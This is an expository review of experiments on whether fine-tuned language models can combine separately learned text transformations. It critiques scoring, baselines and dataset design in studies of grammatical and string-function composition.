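# Recombining learned transformations in fine-tuned language models: evidence, limits and explanations

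## What it means to recombine learned transformations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, define it as recombining previously learned elements to map a new input made up of those elements to its correct output. People do this whenever they understand a sentence they have never heard before. It is less clear how far language models do it. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. One way to test this ability is to teach a model several operations on text separately and then ask for two of them together. Most controlled experiments of this sort use small models, with 8 billion or fewer parameters (or weights), the numbers adjusted during training. Their results bear on an older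 dispute about systematicity, the idea that anyone who can handle some combinations of parts can also handle related ones.

### One sentence, two transformations

The sentence "The baker took the muffin away" becomes "The muffin was taken away by the baker" in the passive, and the passive becomes "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" as a question. The example comes from a dataset that Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) built for a grammar experiment in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*.

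Each of these two steps is a transformation, a rule that turns one text into another, and can be treated as a function. Let s be the baker's sentence, A the passive transformation and B question formation. Then A(s) is the passive statement and B(A(s)) is the passive question. Applying B to the output of A is called composition, and A(s) is the intermediate result. The transformation written next to s is applied first.

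The order of the transformations matters here. Chen and colleagues define question formation as moving an auxiliary or modal verb to the front of the sentence. The baker's sentence has no auxiliary until the passive adds "was". Forming the question first gives "Did the baker take the muffin away?", which no longer has the plain subject-verb-object form that the passive rule requires, so A(B(s)) is undefined under these rules. In Chen and colleagues' formal set-up, each transformation applies only to a certain set of sentences, and some outputs belong to a set to which no further transformation applies.

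Two operations on a string of digits can usually be applied in either order, but the order can change the result. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives the example of 26647378. Shifting it one place to the left, with the first digit moving to the end, gives 66473782, and then swapping each adjacent pair gives 66747328. Swapping first and then shifting gives 24637876. But 18 of the 27 ordered pairs of digit operations in that study commute, meaning that both orders give the same output.

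Suppose that a model's training included passives and questions, but never a passive turned into a question. The passive question is then a held-out combination, meaning a composition that is absent from training even though training covered each of its transformations. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with other pairs of transformations. They train on A(B(s)) and B(C(s)) and test on A(C(s)), so A and C each appear in training combined with B, but never with each other. Training has to cover every part because, if a model has never learned the passive, its failure on passive questions isn't evidence about recombination. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) therefore puts tests in which only some of the transformations are familiar in a separate category, "partially out of distribution".

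### Training and test time

These experiments take a model pretrained on a large body of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs an input with the output the researchers want, such as an active sentence with its passive version. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token of that output, given the input and the output tokens before it.

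Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, U and V, so that the model computes with W + UV. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while U and V, with a shared dimension of 8, hold 65,536 in total. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports that in its own experiments LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store.

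In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that when a program can verify the answer, the score is often just 1 or 0. "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" then scores 1, while a near miss scores 0, the same as gibberish. This gives the model much less information than SFT does. Thinking Machines put it at roughly one bit per attempt, while the amount from SFT grows with the number of tokens. A model that never produces the right answer gets no reward to learn from.

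Whichever transformations are combined, the answer can be direct or step by step. A direct answer contains only the final output, while a step-by-step answer includes each intermediate result before it. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, one transformation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, which turns APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, which gives CCYN. The direct answer is CCYN, and the step-by-step answer is NCCY followed by CCYN. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to training. They train direct models on final outputs only and step-by-step models on the intermediate results as well.

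Once a step-by-step answer contains NCCY, the model can read it like any other input and has only one transformation left to apply, of a kind it has already practised. In a direct answer, any computation of NCCY has to happen inside the network. One can also use two calls, running the model once for A and feeding the output back in as a fresh input for B. The surrounding program, not the model, then composes the two transformations.

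"Test time" here means that the weights are fixed. The model receives a sentence and the names of the transformations, and must produce the combination using what it learned in training, with or without written steps. Test-time training differs, despite its name, because it updates the weights on examples that come with the test item, so the model has in effect practised the task before it answers. In-context learning keeps the weights fixed but puts worked examples in the prompt, from which the model can infer the rule. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studies this form of composition, using prompts with examples of the simple tasks and a few of the composite one. A model can do well there by following a pattern in the prompt, which a bare label such as "passive, then question" does not provide.

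### Three kinds of novelty

A test item can be new in several ways, and a high score means something different in each case.

The mildest test of recombination applies a known combination to a new input. For example, a model trained on passive questions about bakers and teachers is given "The gardener watered the roses" to transform in the same way. Random splits, which Hupkes and colleagues describe as standard in the field for decades, divide one pool of data into training and test parts. A random split of passive questions would test exactly this case. Pruthi and colleagues' small models got 90 to 100% of such items right, applying sequences of transformations they had seen in training to new strings. This result is compatible with recombination but does not require it, because a model could learn "passive question" as a single transformation with a compound name, without representing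 the two parts separately.

"Held-out" refers to new combinations of known transformations. For each chain length, Pruthi and colleagues train on a random 80% of the possible sequences and test on the remaining 20%. A model that has seen "sort, then shift" may have to carry out "shift, then sort". This matters in practice because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. If repeats are allowed, ten transformations give 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples. No training set can cover combinations that grow at this rate for long, and *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* gives this as the reason models should learn both the basic skills and how to combine them.

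A chain of three transformations makes a further demand on a model trained only on pairs, which has to keep track of an extra step and apply familiar operations in unfamiliar positions. For example, "It seems that the baker took the muffin away" can become "The baker seems to have taken the muffin away", then "The muffin seems to have been taken away by the baker", and finally "Does the muffin seem to have been taken away by the baker?" Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, criticise work on RL for often conflating composing skills with handling greater length. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. Training models on chains of historical facts removed most of the excess failure at the lengths included in training, but the gain carried over only weakly to neighbouring lengths. Averaging results over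 held-out pairs and longer chains would hide such a gap between lengths.

Here, a combination is new if it did not appear in fine-tuning. A pretrained model has certainly read passive questions, which are common in English. Pruthi and colleagues point out that when the training data is unknown, one often cannot tell whether a good score reflects recombination or earlier exposure. Artificial strings are useful partly because pretraining is much less likely to have covered their rules. The possibility of earlier exposure also makes failures on English easier to interpret than successes, because a model that fails on a held-out grammatical combination has done so despite any help from pretraining.

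### What score to expect

No model applies single transformations perfectly, so it should fail on some combinations even if combining them adds no difficulty. If a model gets the passive right with probability p and the question right with probability q, and the two successes are independent, it should get the combination right with probability pq. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) uses this baseline for pairs of school mathematics problems in which the answer to the first problem is a number in the second. It defines the "reasoning gap" as the measured accuracy on pairs minus the product of the two separate accuracies.

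In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model fine-tuned with LoRA scored 96.4% on single transformations by exact match, which counts an output only if it is identical to the target. If each step has this average accuracy, the expected score is 0.964 × 0.964 = 92.9% on a pair and about 80% on a chain of six. A score of 90% on pairs would therefore be close to the expected score, but a score of 40% would need another explanation.

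The product baseline rests on several assumptions. The exact probability that both steps succeed is the probability that A succeeds times the probability that B succeeds given that A did. The baseline replaces the second factor with q, the accuracy of B measured alone.

The product pq ignores the possibility that the two steps tend to fail on the same items. Long, tangled sentences may be hard both to passivise and to turn into questions, in which case the failures overlap and the true figure is higher than pq. This hardly matters at high accuracies. If both are 0.964, the joint success rate must lie between 0.928 (the failures never overlap) and 0.964 (they always do). If both are 0.6, the range is 0.2 to 0.6, and the product of 0.36 is at best a rough guide. Correlated errors therefore cannot explain a near-zero composed score from a model with near-perfect single skills.

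The baseline also assumes that q holds for the inputs B actually receives. In the muffin example, B receives passives, and a model that correctly turns "She can swim" into a question may do worse on sentences with "was" and a by-phrase. Measuring B on correct outputs of A solves this problem. Hosseini and colleagues did the equivalent by testing their second problem alone, with the correct number already filled in.

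The product also assumes that adding B to the prompt does not disturb A, and that having just done A does not disturb B. Hosseini and colleagues found both kinds of interference in 2024 models. Some missed details in the first problem, such as the word "each", that they had handled when it stood alone, and some solved the first problem but then did worse on the second than they had in isolation. I would not call this a flaw in the baseline, since a shortfall is largely supposed to detect such interference. The baseline also makes no allowance for the difficulty of working out what a combined label means or which order to follow.

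A model can also get a composed answer right without applying both transformations correctly. If B sorts the digits of a string, the final answer does not show whether A put them in the right order, and if A leaves a string unchanged, the model can skip A and still be right. *When Skills Fail to Compose* addresses skipping by comparing its conditions on strings for which the candidate outputs all differ. It counts a pair of digit skills as interfering when their joint accuracy is significantly below the product of their separate accuracies in at least two of three training runs. It describes its p-values as approximate because the statistical test ignores that the single and composed measurements share inputs.

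Yu and colleagues use a stricter baseline that avoids the product. They include a test item only if the model answers every underlying fact consistently across several rewordings and also gets each sub-question right in isolation, because one correct answer may be luck. The expected score on these items is 100%, so they treat any remaining error as a failure of composition, or at least as an upper bound on it, since formatting slips also count as errors. The consistency requirement removed between 15 and 44% of the items that would have qualified on correct sub-answers alone. This filtering leaves a small sample, with only 11 of the longest chains remaining for one 8-billion-parameter model.

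## A test with grammatical transformations

Chen and colleagues built their dataset to test whether a language model can combine two grammatical operations after training on each one but never on the pair. In one version of the test, an 8-billion-parameter model got 82.74% of trained pairs exactly right but only 4.92% of held-out pairs. A failure to recombine the operations could explain the drop, but so could the scoring or the data.

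### Ten rules and eight pairs

The rules come from transformational grammar, a theory associated with Noam Chomsky that derives the sentences people say from underlying forms. The dataset has 19,100 examples that each apply one of ten transformations. Another 3,881 examples apply two transformations in a row. These cover eight pairs, with 466 to 499 examples each.

| Transformation | Input | Output | Examples |
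|---|---|---|---|
| Extraposition | The book on the table disappeared | The book disappeared on the table | 1,999 |
| Question formation | She can swim | Can she swim? | 1,917 |
| Passive 1 | The teacher graded the exams | The exams were graded by the teacher | 1,785 |
| Passive 2 | I consider him intelligent | I consider him to be intelligent | 1,996 |
| Passive 3 | The scientist discovered the formula | The formula was discovered by the scientist | 1,421 |
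| Raising 1 | It seems that John is happy | John seems to be happy | 2,000 |
| Raising 2 | Mary seems to be tired | It seems that Mary is tired | 1,982 |
| Raising 3 | John seems to me to be honest | It seems to me that John is honest | 2,000 |
| V-movement 1 | The children; to play outside | The children play outside | 2,000 |
| V-movement 2 | The students; can; solve the problem | The students can solve the problem | 2,000 |

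The list is less varied than it looks, because passive 1 and passive 3 have the same printed pattern and raising 2 is raising 1 in reverse. The single example of passive 2 isn't a passive, although the example of passive 2 inside a pair is ("The corn was put on the table"). A model that learned "passive 2" from the single examples would therefore have learned something different from what the pairs require.

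Chen and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to write each input and output sentence together, giving it a description of the rule, some good examples and a few words to include. They then filtered out duplicates and low-quality examples with repetitions or irrelevant tokens. This filter would not catch a fluent sentence that breaks the rule in its label. Because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference outputs, exact match measures agreement with its wording, even where English allows several. This did little harm on single transformations, where the best models matched the reference 96.40% of the time, but two steps leave more room for variation.

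### The scores

The model was Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its prompt consists of a label, such as "Transform (A)", and a sentence. For a pair of transformations, the label joins two letters, as in "A+B". Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model in three ways. In one version, they trained all the weights. For the other two, they used LoRA, which trained roughly 40 million parameters, 0.52% as many as in the first version. The step-by-step LoRA model trained on pairs with their intermediate results, and the direct LoRA model trained on pairs with only the final sentence.

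Besides exact match, Chen and colleagues report partial match, which counts an output if its word overlap with the target is at least 0.8. The table below gives the full results, with exact match before partial match in each cell.

| Test items | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, step-by-step model | LoRA, direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformations | 54.80% / 60.10% | 96.40% / 98.80% | 96.40% / 98.60% |
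| Trained pairs | 37.20% / 40.80% | 0.00% / 86.95% | 0.00% / 81.89% |
| Trained pairs, with intermediate | not reported | 82.74% / 84.56% | 74.37% / 75.79% |
| Held-out pairs | not reported | 0.00% / 45.83% | 0.00% / 49.25% |
| Held-out pairs, with intermediate | not reported | 4.92% / 9.85% | 8.54% / 32.16% |

Full fine-tuning performed poorly even on single transformations. Chen and colleagues blame the small dataset, which they think led to unstable training and overfitting. They did not test this model on held-out pairs. Since Thinking Machines found that LoRA and full fine-tuning perform about equally well on small datasets, the training settings may partly explain the 42-point gap.

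Without intermediates, neither LoRA model produced an exact match on any pair, held-out or trained. Since the models failed even on the combinations they had practised, the 0% on held-out pairs is not evidence about whether they can recombine transformations.

The 0% on trained pairs also seems unlikely to reflect what the models could do. Pruthi and colleagues' much smaller models did well on trained sequences. In Chen and colleagues' table, the fully fine-tuned model scored 37.20% on trained pairs, although it averaged only 54.8% on single transformations. If its errors were independent, it should have scored about 30% on pairs (0.548 × 0.548), so it did slightly better than the product baseline. When a LoRA model scores 96.40% on single transformations and 0% on pairs, it suggests that the model's output didn't match the form of the reference answer or that the model tended to stop after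 one step. Sample outputs would show which explanation is right.

### What "with intermediate" means

Chen and colleagues describe the remaining rows, those with intermediates, in two inconsistent ways. When they explain the method, they say the model receives only the input sentence and the label, has to write both the intermediate and the final sentence, and is scored on whether its output contains both. When they discuss the results, they refer to the effect of "providing the first intermediate result", which suggests that the prompt already contains A(s) and the model only has to apply B.

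If the model has to write both sentences, the rows with intermediates are stricter, which would explain why the step-by-step model's partial match on held-out pairs falls from 45.83% to 9.85%. The same requirement might also explain that model's zeros, since no output could be identical to the target if the model wrote two sentences where the reference had one. But the direct model never saw an intermediate result for a pair during training, so it is hard to see how it could have written both sentences correctly for 74.37% of trained pairs or beaten the step-by-step model on held-out ones.

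If the prompt supplies the intermediate sentence, that would explain the direct model's 74.37%, because the model would only have to apply the remaining transformation. But a held-out item would then require a single familiar transformation of a correct sentence, so the expected score would be around 96%, rather than the 93% expected for two steps in a row. A score of 4.92% would mean that the model could not work out from the new label "A+C" that it should apply C next. This would be a failure to interpret an instruction, with no hidden intermediate result involved. It would also be odd for partial match to fall from 45.83% to 9.85% when the model gets more help.

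Neither account explains the whole table, but the comparison between trained and held-out pairs is still valid as long as Chen and colleagues used the same procedure for both, and nothing in the paper suggests otherwise. From trained to held-out pairs, exact match falls by 78 points for the step-by-step model and by 66 for the direct model. These drops are the study's main evidence that new combinations are harder than old ones. The direct model's small lead on held-out pairs (8.54% against 4.92%) deserves less weight because the table doesn't report the spread across training runs.

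### How partial match can miss a whole step

Chen and colleagues take the high partial scores as a sign that the model captured aspects of the rules. They measure Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. This measure doesn't depend on word order, which is most of what a rule such as question formation changes.

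Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the passive statement "The muffin was taken away by the baker" and the passive question "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" contain the same seven distinct words, so their overlap is 7/7 = 1.0. A model that made the sentence passive but didn't turn it into a question would therefore get a perfect partial score.

This depends on how the scoring program splits the text, which Chen and colleagues don't specify. If "baker." and "baker?" count as different words, the overlap is 6/8 = 0.75, just short of the threshold. If the program also distinguishes capital letters, the overlap falls to 5/10 = 0.5. Longer sentences pass more easily. When only the last word differs, nine distinct words are enough.

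As with the muffin example, the first step alone is enough to pass on partial match in every example of a trained pair that Chen and colleagues print, if capitals and punctuation are ignored. "The corn was put on the table" has the same words as its question. A sentence about a book review has the same words before and after extraposition. "The children play outside" shares four of the five words in "Do the children play outside?", which is exactly 0.8. A model that always stopped after one transformation would therefore score zero on exact match and very well on partial match. Both LoRA models show this pattern on trained pairs, with 0.00% exact and more than 80% partial.

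### The two held-out pairs

The results table lists the held-out pairs only as "A+C" and "H+E". If the letters follow the order in which Chen and colleagues list the ten transformations, A is extraposition, C is passive 1, E is passive 3 and H is raising 3. Both combinations are among the eight pairs in the dataset, which supports this inference. However, the paper's sample prompt uses the label A for a passive, though that may be only illustrative.

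The percentages support the inference. The dataset has 496 examples of extraposition plus passive 1 and 499 of raising 3 plus passive 3, 995 in total. All six non-zero scores on held-out pairs correspond to whole numbers of items out of 995. For example, 4.92% is 49 items and 8.54% is 85. No other two pairs in the dataset have a total that fits all six scores.

If the inference is right, both held-out pairs have problems. The printed example for extraposition plus passive starts from "The student from the university wrote the essay". Extraposition moves "from the university" to the end, giving "The student wrote the essay from the university", and the passive of that is "The essay was written from the university by the student". Hardly anyone would write this instead of the natural passive, "The essay was written by the student from the university", which scores zero on exact match. Pretraining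 usually helps with English, but here it makes the model less likely to give the reference answer, so a failure on this pair is weak evidence.

The natural passive also contains exactly the same words as the reference, so a model that did not apply extraposition would still pass the partial match (again with capitals and punctuation removed).

Raising 3 plus passive 3 has a worse problem, because its printed example applies raising 3 in reverse. As a single transformation, raising 3 turns "John seems to me to be honest" into "It seems to me that John is honest". The example of the pair starts with "It seems that the chef placed the ingredients on the counter", which already has the form that raising 3 produces, and moves the chef to the front to give "The chef seems to place the ingredients on the counter". The passive then gives "The ingredients seem to be placed on the counter by the chef".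 A model that had learned raising 3 perfectly from its 2,000 single examples would have learned the reverse of the operation this item needs.

If all 499 examples of the pair run in the wrong direction, a model that followed its training exactly could get at most 496 of the 995 items right, or 49.8%. If every exact match came from the other pair, the step-by-step model would score 49 out of 496 (9.9%) on that pair and the direct model 85 out of 496 (17.1%). These scores are still far below the 82.74% and 74.37% on trained pairs. So the reversed rule can roughly halve the held-out score, but it can't account for most of the drop. The reversal may also matter less than this, because raising 3 appears in training in another pair, with question formation. Chen and colleagues print no example of that pair, so its direction is unknown.

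The reversal might also explain the partial scores on held-out pairs. In the printed example with the chef, leaving out either step gives an overlap of only 0.5, which fails, but in the example with the student, the passive alone passes. A model that only ever made the passive would pass on about half of the 995 items, which is close to the reported scores without intermediates (45.83% and 49.25%). This explanation is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two pairs. If it is right, a partial match of nearly 50% is not evidence of composition.

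Another gap in the design is that Chen and colleagues report results for only one choice of held-out pairs, so it is unknown how a model would score on those two pairs after training on them. These two pairs may be harder than the other six. Training a second model with different pairs held out would show how much of the drop comes from novelty. Whether the six remaining pairs give enough practice for the held-out ones is a separate question about coverage.

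### Separate representations

Chen and colleagues trained the direct model to test their "disentanglement hypothesis". A model trained only on the inputs and final outputs of paired transformations might learn to represent each transformation as a separate operation in order to predict those outputs well, and could then combine the transformations in new pairs. The hypothesis draws partly on theoretical work about recovering causal structure from observational data, and also on *Memory Mosaics* by Zhang, Nolte and colleagues (2024). They describe networks of associative memories that acquire compositional abilities in a comparatively transparent way, which they call "predictive disentanglement". These networks are an alternative to the transformer architecture that Llama uses, so Llama may not behave the same way.

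The experiment was easier than the hypothesis requires, because the direct model was also trained on the individual transformations and did not have to extract them from the pairs. The result is still hard to use, because the direct model scored 0% without intermediates on both trained and held-out pairs, and its 8.54% comes from the test whose procedure is unclear. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully disentangle the operations. This is a reasonable reading of the drop, but the data problems make it less secure than it appears from the scores.

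They also looked inside two models, where the transformations appear to be very well separated. One was Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model with public checkpoints from different stages of its training. For each sentence s, they averaged the last layer's activations (the numbers the network computes for each token) to get a vector h(s). They then computed Δ_A(s) = h(A(s)) − h(s), which measures how a transformation A, such as the passive, shifts the sentence's representation. These differences form a distinct cluster for each transformation, and related transformations, such as the three passives, are close together.

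Some of this clustering would occur even if the model represented only vocabulary, because each transformation adds its own tokens. A passive adds "was" and "by", a raised sentence adds "seems to", and a question ends in a question mark. An average over tokens will reflect these additions.

Chen and colleagues also measured the length of these difference vectors during training. It grew steadily, with a sharp rise around step 64,000 of 143,000, which they interpret as a phase transition in the model's sensitivity to syntax. In the abstract, they write that this growth correlates with performance on complex reasoning tasks. In the body of the paper, they report in one place that it aligns more closely with next-word prediction than with reasoning benchmarks, on which so small a model improved little, and in another place they state the opposite. The correlation supports very little, because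 raw distances can also grow when activations in general get larger, and many quantities rise together during training.

In the other model, the fine-tuned Llama, Chen and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space for each transformation that separates its examples from all the rest. They used linear discriminant analysis, which takes the difference between the two group averages and adjusts it for the spread within the groups. The separation was nearly perfect. This is unsurprising if the prompts in this analysis carried their labels, as they did in fine-tuning, because the label alone would be enough to separate the groups.

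To find out which parts of the network contributed most to the correct prediction, the researchers set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured how far the probability of the correct token fell. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. The MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%, and no single head was indispensable. The last third of the network accounted for 38% of the effect, only a little more than an even spread would produce, although the paper describes the effect as concentrated there. The researchers got a clearer result when they decoded a prediction from each layer in turn. The correct token's probability was near zero before layer 20 of 32 and rose steeply from layer 24.

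All of these analyses use single transformations. Chen and colleagues left out the pairs on purpose, to avoid mixing the effects of two operations, so the results don't show how transformations combine.

Separable representations show that the network registers which transformation it is dealing with. Composition needs more than that. The network has to carry out the second transformation on the result of the first, and the difference vectors make the gap visible. For any two transformations,

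h(C(A(s))) − h(s) = Δ_A(s) + Δ_C(A(s)).

This holds by definition. The open question is about the last term, the shift that C produces on a sentence A has already changed. The clusters show that Δ_C(s) is similar across ordinary sentences, but not that Δ_C(A(s)) looks the same, or that the model can produce the right words when it has to apply both transformations itself. Adding the typical shifts for A and C would not be enough either, because the sum is the same in both orders, while the result of the transformations often depends on their order.

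Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, show that composition can fail even when the representations are perfectly separate from the start. Their networks receive two coordinates, x and y, through separate input neurons and have to draw a blurry dot at that position. Training leaves out a region in the centre of the image, so it covers every value of x and every value of y but not every combination. For positions in the missing region, the networks typically draw several dots, because they overlay memorised images that have the right x with others that have the right y. Layer-by-layer measurements show that the two coordinates become mixed on the way to the output.

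The networks composed well when the researchers changed the architecture or added training data to force them to render each coordinate in the space of the image itself. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), an earlier paper on images, examines the same puzzle of why highly disentangled models fail on new combinations. It suggests that the model may infer the right values but be unable to turn an unfamiliar combination of them into an output. Llama might likewise represent "extraposition" and "passive" very distinctly but be unable to produce a sentence that combines them.

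The kind of separation matters too. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) distinguishes being able to decode a concept from a representation, which is what Chen and colleagues tested, from a stronger linear structure, in which the representation of an orange square is roughly the sum of a part for "orange" and a part for "square". With the linear structure, a model can in principle generalise perfectly after seeing two combinations for each concept value, but with decodability alone it may need to see every pairing. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) is about what must be true of a model's representations if it does generalise. A model can meet such a necessary condition and still fail to generalise. Both papers study image recognition, where the order of the parts doesn't matter, so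 even the linear structure would not capture the order in which transformations are applied.

Representations may still matter. *When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* argues that sequence models fail to recombine familiar elements because their internal states mix up which element is present with the relation that governs it, not because training lacked coverage. If so, Llama could have a clear representation of "passive" that is tied to the positions and the other transformations it appeared with during training. The probes on single transformations would not detect this. A direct test would be to run the same probes on pairs and check whether the passive is represented the same way after extraposition as it is alone.

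### An earlier success at classification

An older experiment on English grammar had much better results. In *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LITin)*, Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020) studied natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They used a hand-built computer grammar of English to transform existing sentence pairs. For instance, "Alice is driving a car" and "Alice is playing piano" contradict each other, but changing one to the future tense and the other to the past makes the correct label neutral.

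RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, did badly on such changes at first. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on single transformations and tested it on compositions it had not seen. These combined a change of tense with either a passive or an it-cleft ("It is Alice who will be driving a car"). On one of the two standard datasets they used, the largest version of RoBERTa classified 60 of 61 pass​ive items correctly with one way of assigning the tenses and 56 of 59 with the other. For it-clefts, the results were 252 of 288 and 197 of 259. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy on these four sets ranged from 6 to 34%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had learned something systematic about the transformations.

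This task differs from the one Chen and colleagues set. The grammar program transformed the sentences, and RoBERTa only had to choose one of three labels. The correct label was neutral for every composed item. A model that had learned to answer "neutral" whenever one sentence is in the past tense and the other in the future would do well without combining any transformations, as long as the passive did not hide the tenses. Li and colleagues raise this possibility for the single transformations. The weaker results on it-clefts also fit this explanation, since an it-cleft puts a present-tense "is" near the start of both sentences, which makes the tense mismatch harder to spot.

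## When a combination counts as new

Chen and colleagues count a pair of transformations as new if it was absent from their training data. Pruthi and colleagues think this definition is too loose. An unseen sequence can have exactly the same effect as a trained one, so a model can get it right without combining anything. An unseen sequence can also put a transformation in a position it never occupied in training, and a model may then fail even if it is good at combining transformations in the positions it has practised. Their experiments suggest that these two properties, composition equivalence and module coverage, account for much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

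### Different sequences, same result

Two sequences of transformations are composition equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The simplest examples use an identity step, which leaves the string unchanged. "Shift, then do nothing" and "do nothing, then shift" have different labels but compute the same function.

A less obvious example from Pruthi and colleagues uses three operations on strings. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter (the alphabetically earliest if there is a tie), and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. The sequence filter, mode, sort turns "banana" into "aaa", then "a", which sorting leaves unchanged. The sequence mode, sort, filter produces "a" in its first step, and the other two steps leave it unchanged. With "bobby", however, the first sequence gives "o", while the second reduces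 the string to "b" and then filters it out, leaving an empty string. The two sequences are equivalent on strings whose most frequent letter is a vowel, but not on all strings.

Sequences that are equivalent to each other form a class. The degree of shared equivalences is then

δ = (test sequences whose class contains a training sequence) / (all test sequences).

If δ is 0, every test sequence computes a function that no training sequence computes. If δ is 1, every test sequence computes the same function as some training sequence, even though its list of labels never appears in training.

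Exact equivalence is too strict for finding all the overlaps that could help a model, so Pruthi and colleagues used an estimate. They ran all the sequences on 1,000 random strings, linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings, and treated each connected group as a class. This is much looser than the definition, since two sequences that never agree can end up in the same class if both are linked to a third. The low threshold suits a test set meant to exclude even weak overlaps, but "shared equivalence" in these experiments often means partial agreement.

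In the vowel example, the two sequences agree on about 58% of strings, enough for a direct link at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%. The strings in the experiments have six different letters, so the mode of a fresh string is its alphabetically earliest letter. The sequences agree when that letter is a vowel, which happens in 34.8% of strings. Another 23.6% have no vowels, and both sequences should then return a blank.

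### Measuring coverage

Coverage concerns where the transformations stand. Pruthi and colleagues compare how often each one appears in each position in the test sequences with how often it does so in training. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when something common in the test was rare in training:

D(test ‖ train) = Σ p_test × ln(p_test / p_train).

Suppose that only "sort" and "shift" can come first. In training, "sort" comes first 90% of the time and "shift" 10%, while in the test each comes first half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be 1.61 if "shift" came first in only 1% of training sequences, and infinite if "shift" never came first. Swapping the training and test mixes lowers the divergence from 0.51 to 0.37, because a model that has practised both equally is better prepared for a lopsided test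 than a model trained on the lopsided mix is for an equal one.

The position-wise shift is the average of this divergence over all positions in the chain. The pairwise shift applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring transformations. It is useful for longer chains, where an unseen sequence can consist entirely of pairs that appeared in training. For example, a model may have seen "sort, shift" in one chain and "shift, filter" in another before it has to do "sort, shift, filter". For chains of two, the pairwise shift can't distinguish easy tests from hard ones, because a held-out pair is by definition absent from training and the formula always gives infinity.

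### Experiments with small transformers

The cleanest experiment uses six random bijections, each of which replaces letters according to its own one-to-one table. Pruthi and colleagues used each bijection at most once in a chain, which gives 30 ordered pairs and 720 chains of six. They checked on 1,000 strings that no two chains computed the same function, then trained three-layer transformers from scratch on their usual random 80% of the chains of each length.

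Direct models got 0% of the held-out chains right at every length from two to six, although they had learned the trained chains well. Step-by-step models got nearly all the held-out chains right. A 12-layer direct model did no better than the smaller one.

When the researchers padded the chains with identity steps, the direct models also became nearly perfect. Six bijections and one identity step have 5,040 possible orders but compute only 720 different functions, because the identity step can go in any of seven places without changing the result. A random split will almost always leave at least one version of each function in the training set. The model therefore doesn't have to work out the effect of a new order of bijections. It still has to learn that the position of the identity step doesn't matter, and it had to be trained on four or five of the seven versions before it got the others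 right.

The second set of transformations contains filter, mode, sort, a shift of each letter to the next in the alphabet, and two ways of joining strings. These produce many equivalences without any identity steps. On chains of six, direct models scored 0.4% when training and test shared no equivalence classes, 10.0% when they shared half, 44.9% when they shared 70%, and 78.2% when they shared all of them. If models solved 78% of the test chains with an equivalent in training and failed on the rest, they would have scored about 39% on the half-shared split. Having an equivalent in training is therefore often not enough for a model to solve a chain. Pruthi and colleagues point out that some classes have only four to six members and that many equivalences hold only for some inputs.

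They also repeated the comparison with stricter thresholds for linking two sequences. The table gives the accuracy of direct models.

| Agreement needed for a link | No classes shared | All classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the 95% threshold, two sequences that agree on nine out of ten strings count as unrelated. The test set is then full of near-duplicates of training sequences, and the models score 84% on it. Someone who removes only exact duplicates when building a benchmark could easily mistake that score for evidence of recombination.

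Among the string functions, members of a class tend to end in the same transformations, so holding out a whole class can also remove certain endings from training. Some of the drop from 70% to 4% could therefore come from poor coverage. The result on bijections doesn't have this problem, because the split was random and there were no equivalences, so it is better evidence that these direct models did not recombine what they had learned.

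To isolate coverage, Pruthi and colleagues favoured half of the transformations at each position during training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, the sampling weights differed by a factor of 220. Accuracy fell steadily as this position-wise shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Strong bias can also reduce the number of different training sequences, from 360 to 50 in one case, so they trained comparison models on equally few sequences without the shift. The shift still explained nearly all of the loss in accuracy for bijections and less of it for string functions, where its effect remained significant. A pairwise shift barely reduced accuracy on bijections until some pairs were missing from training altogether.

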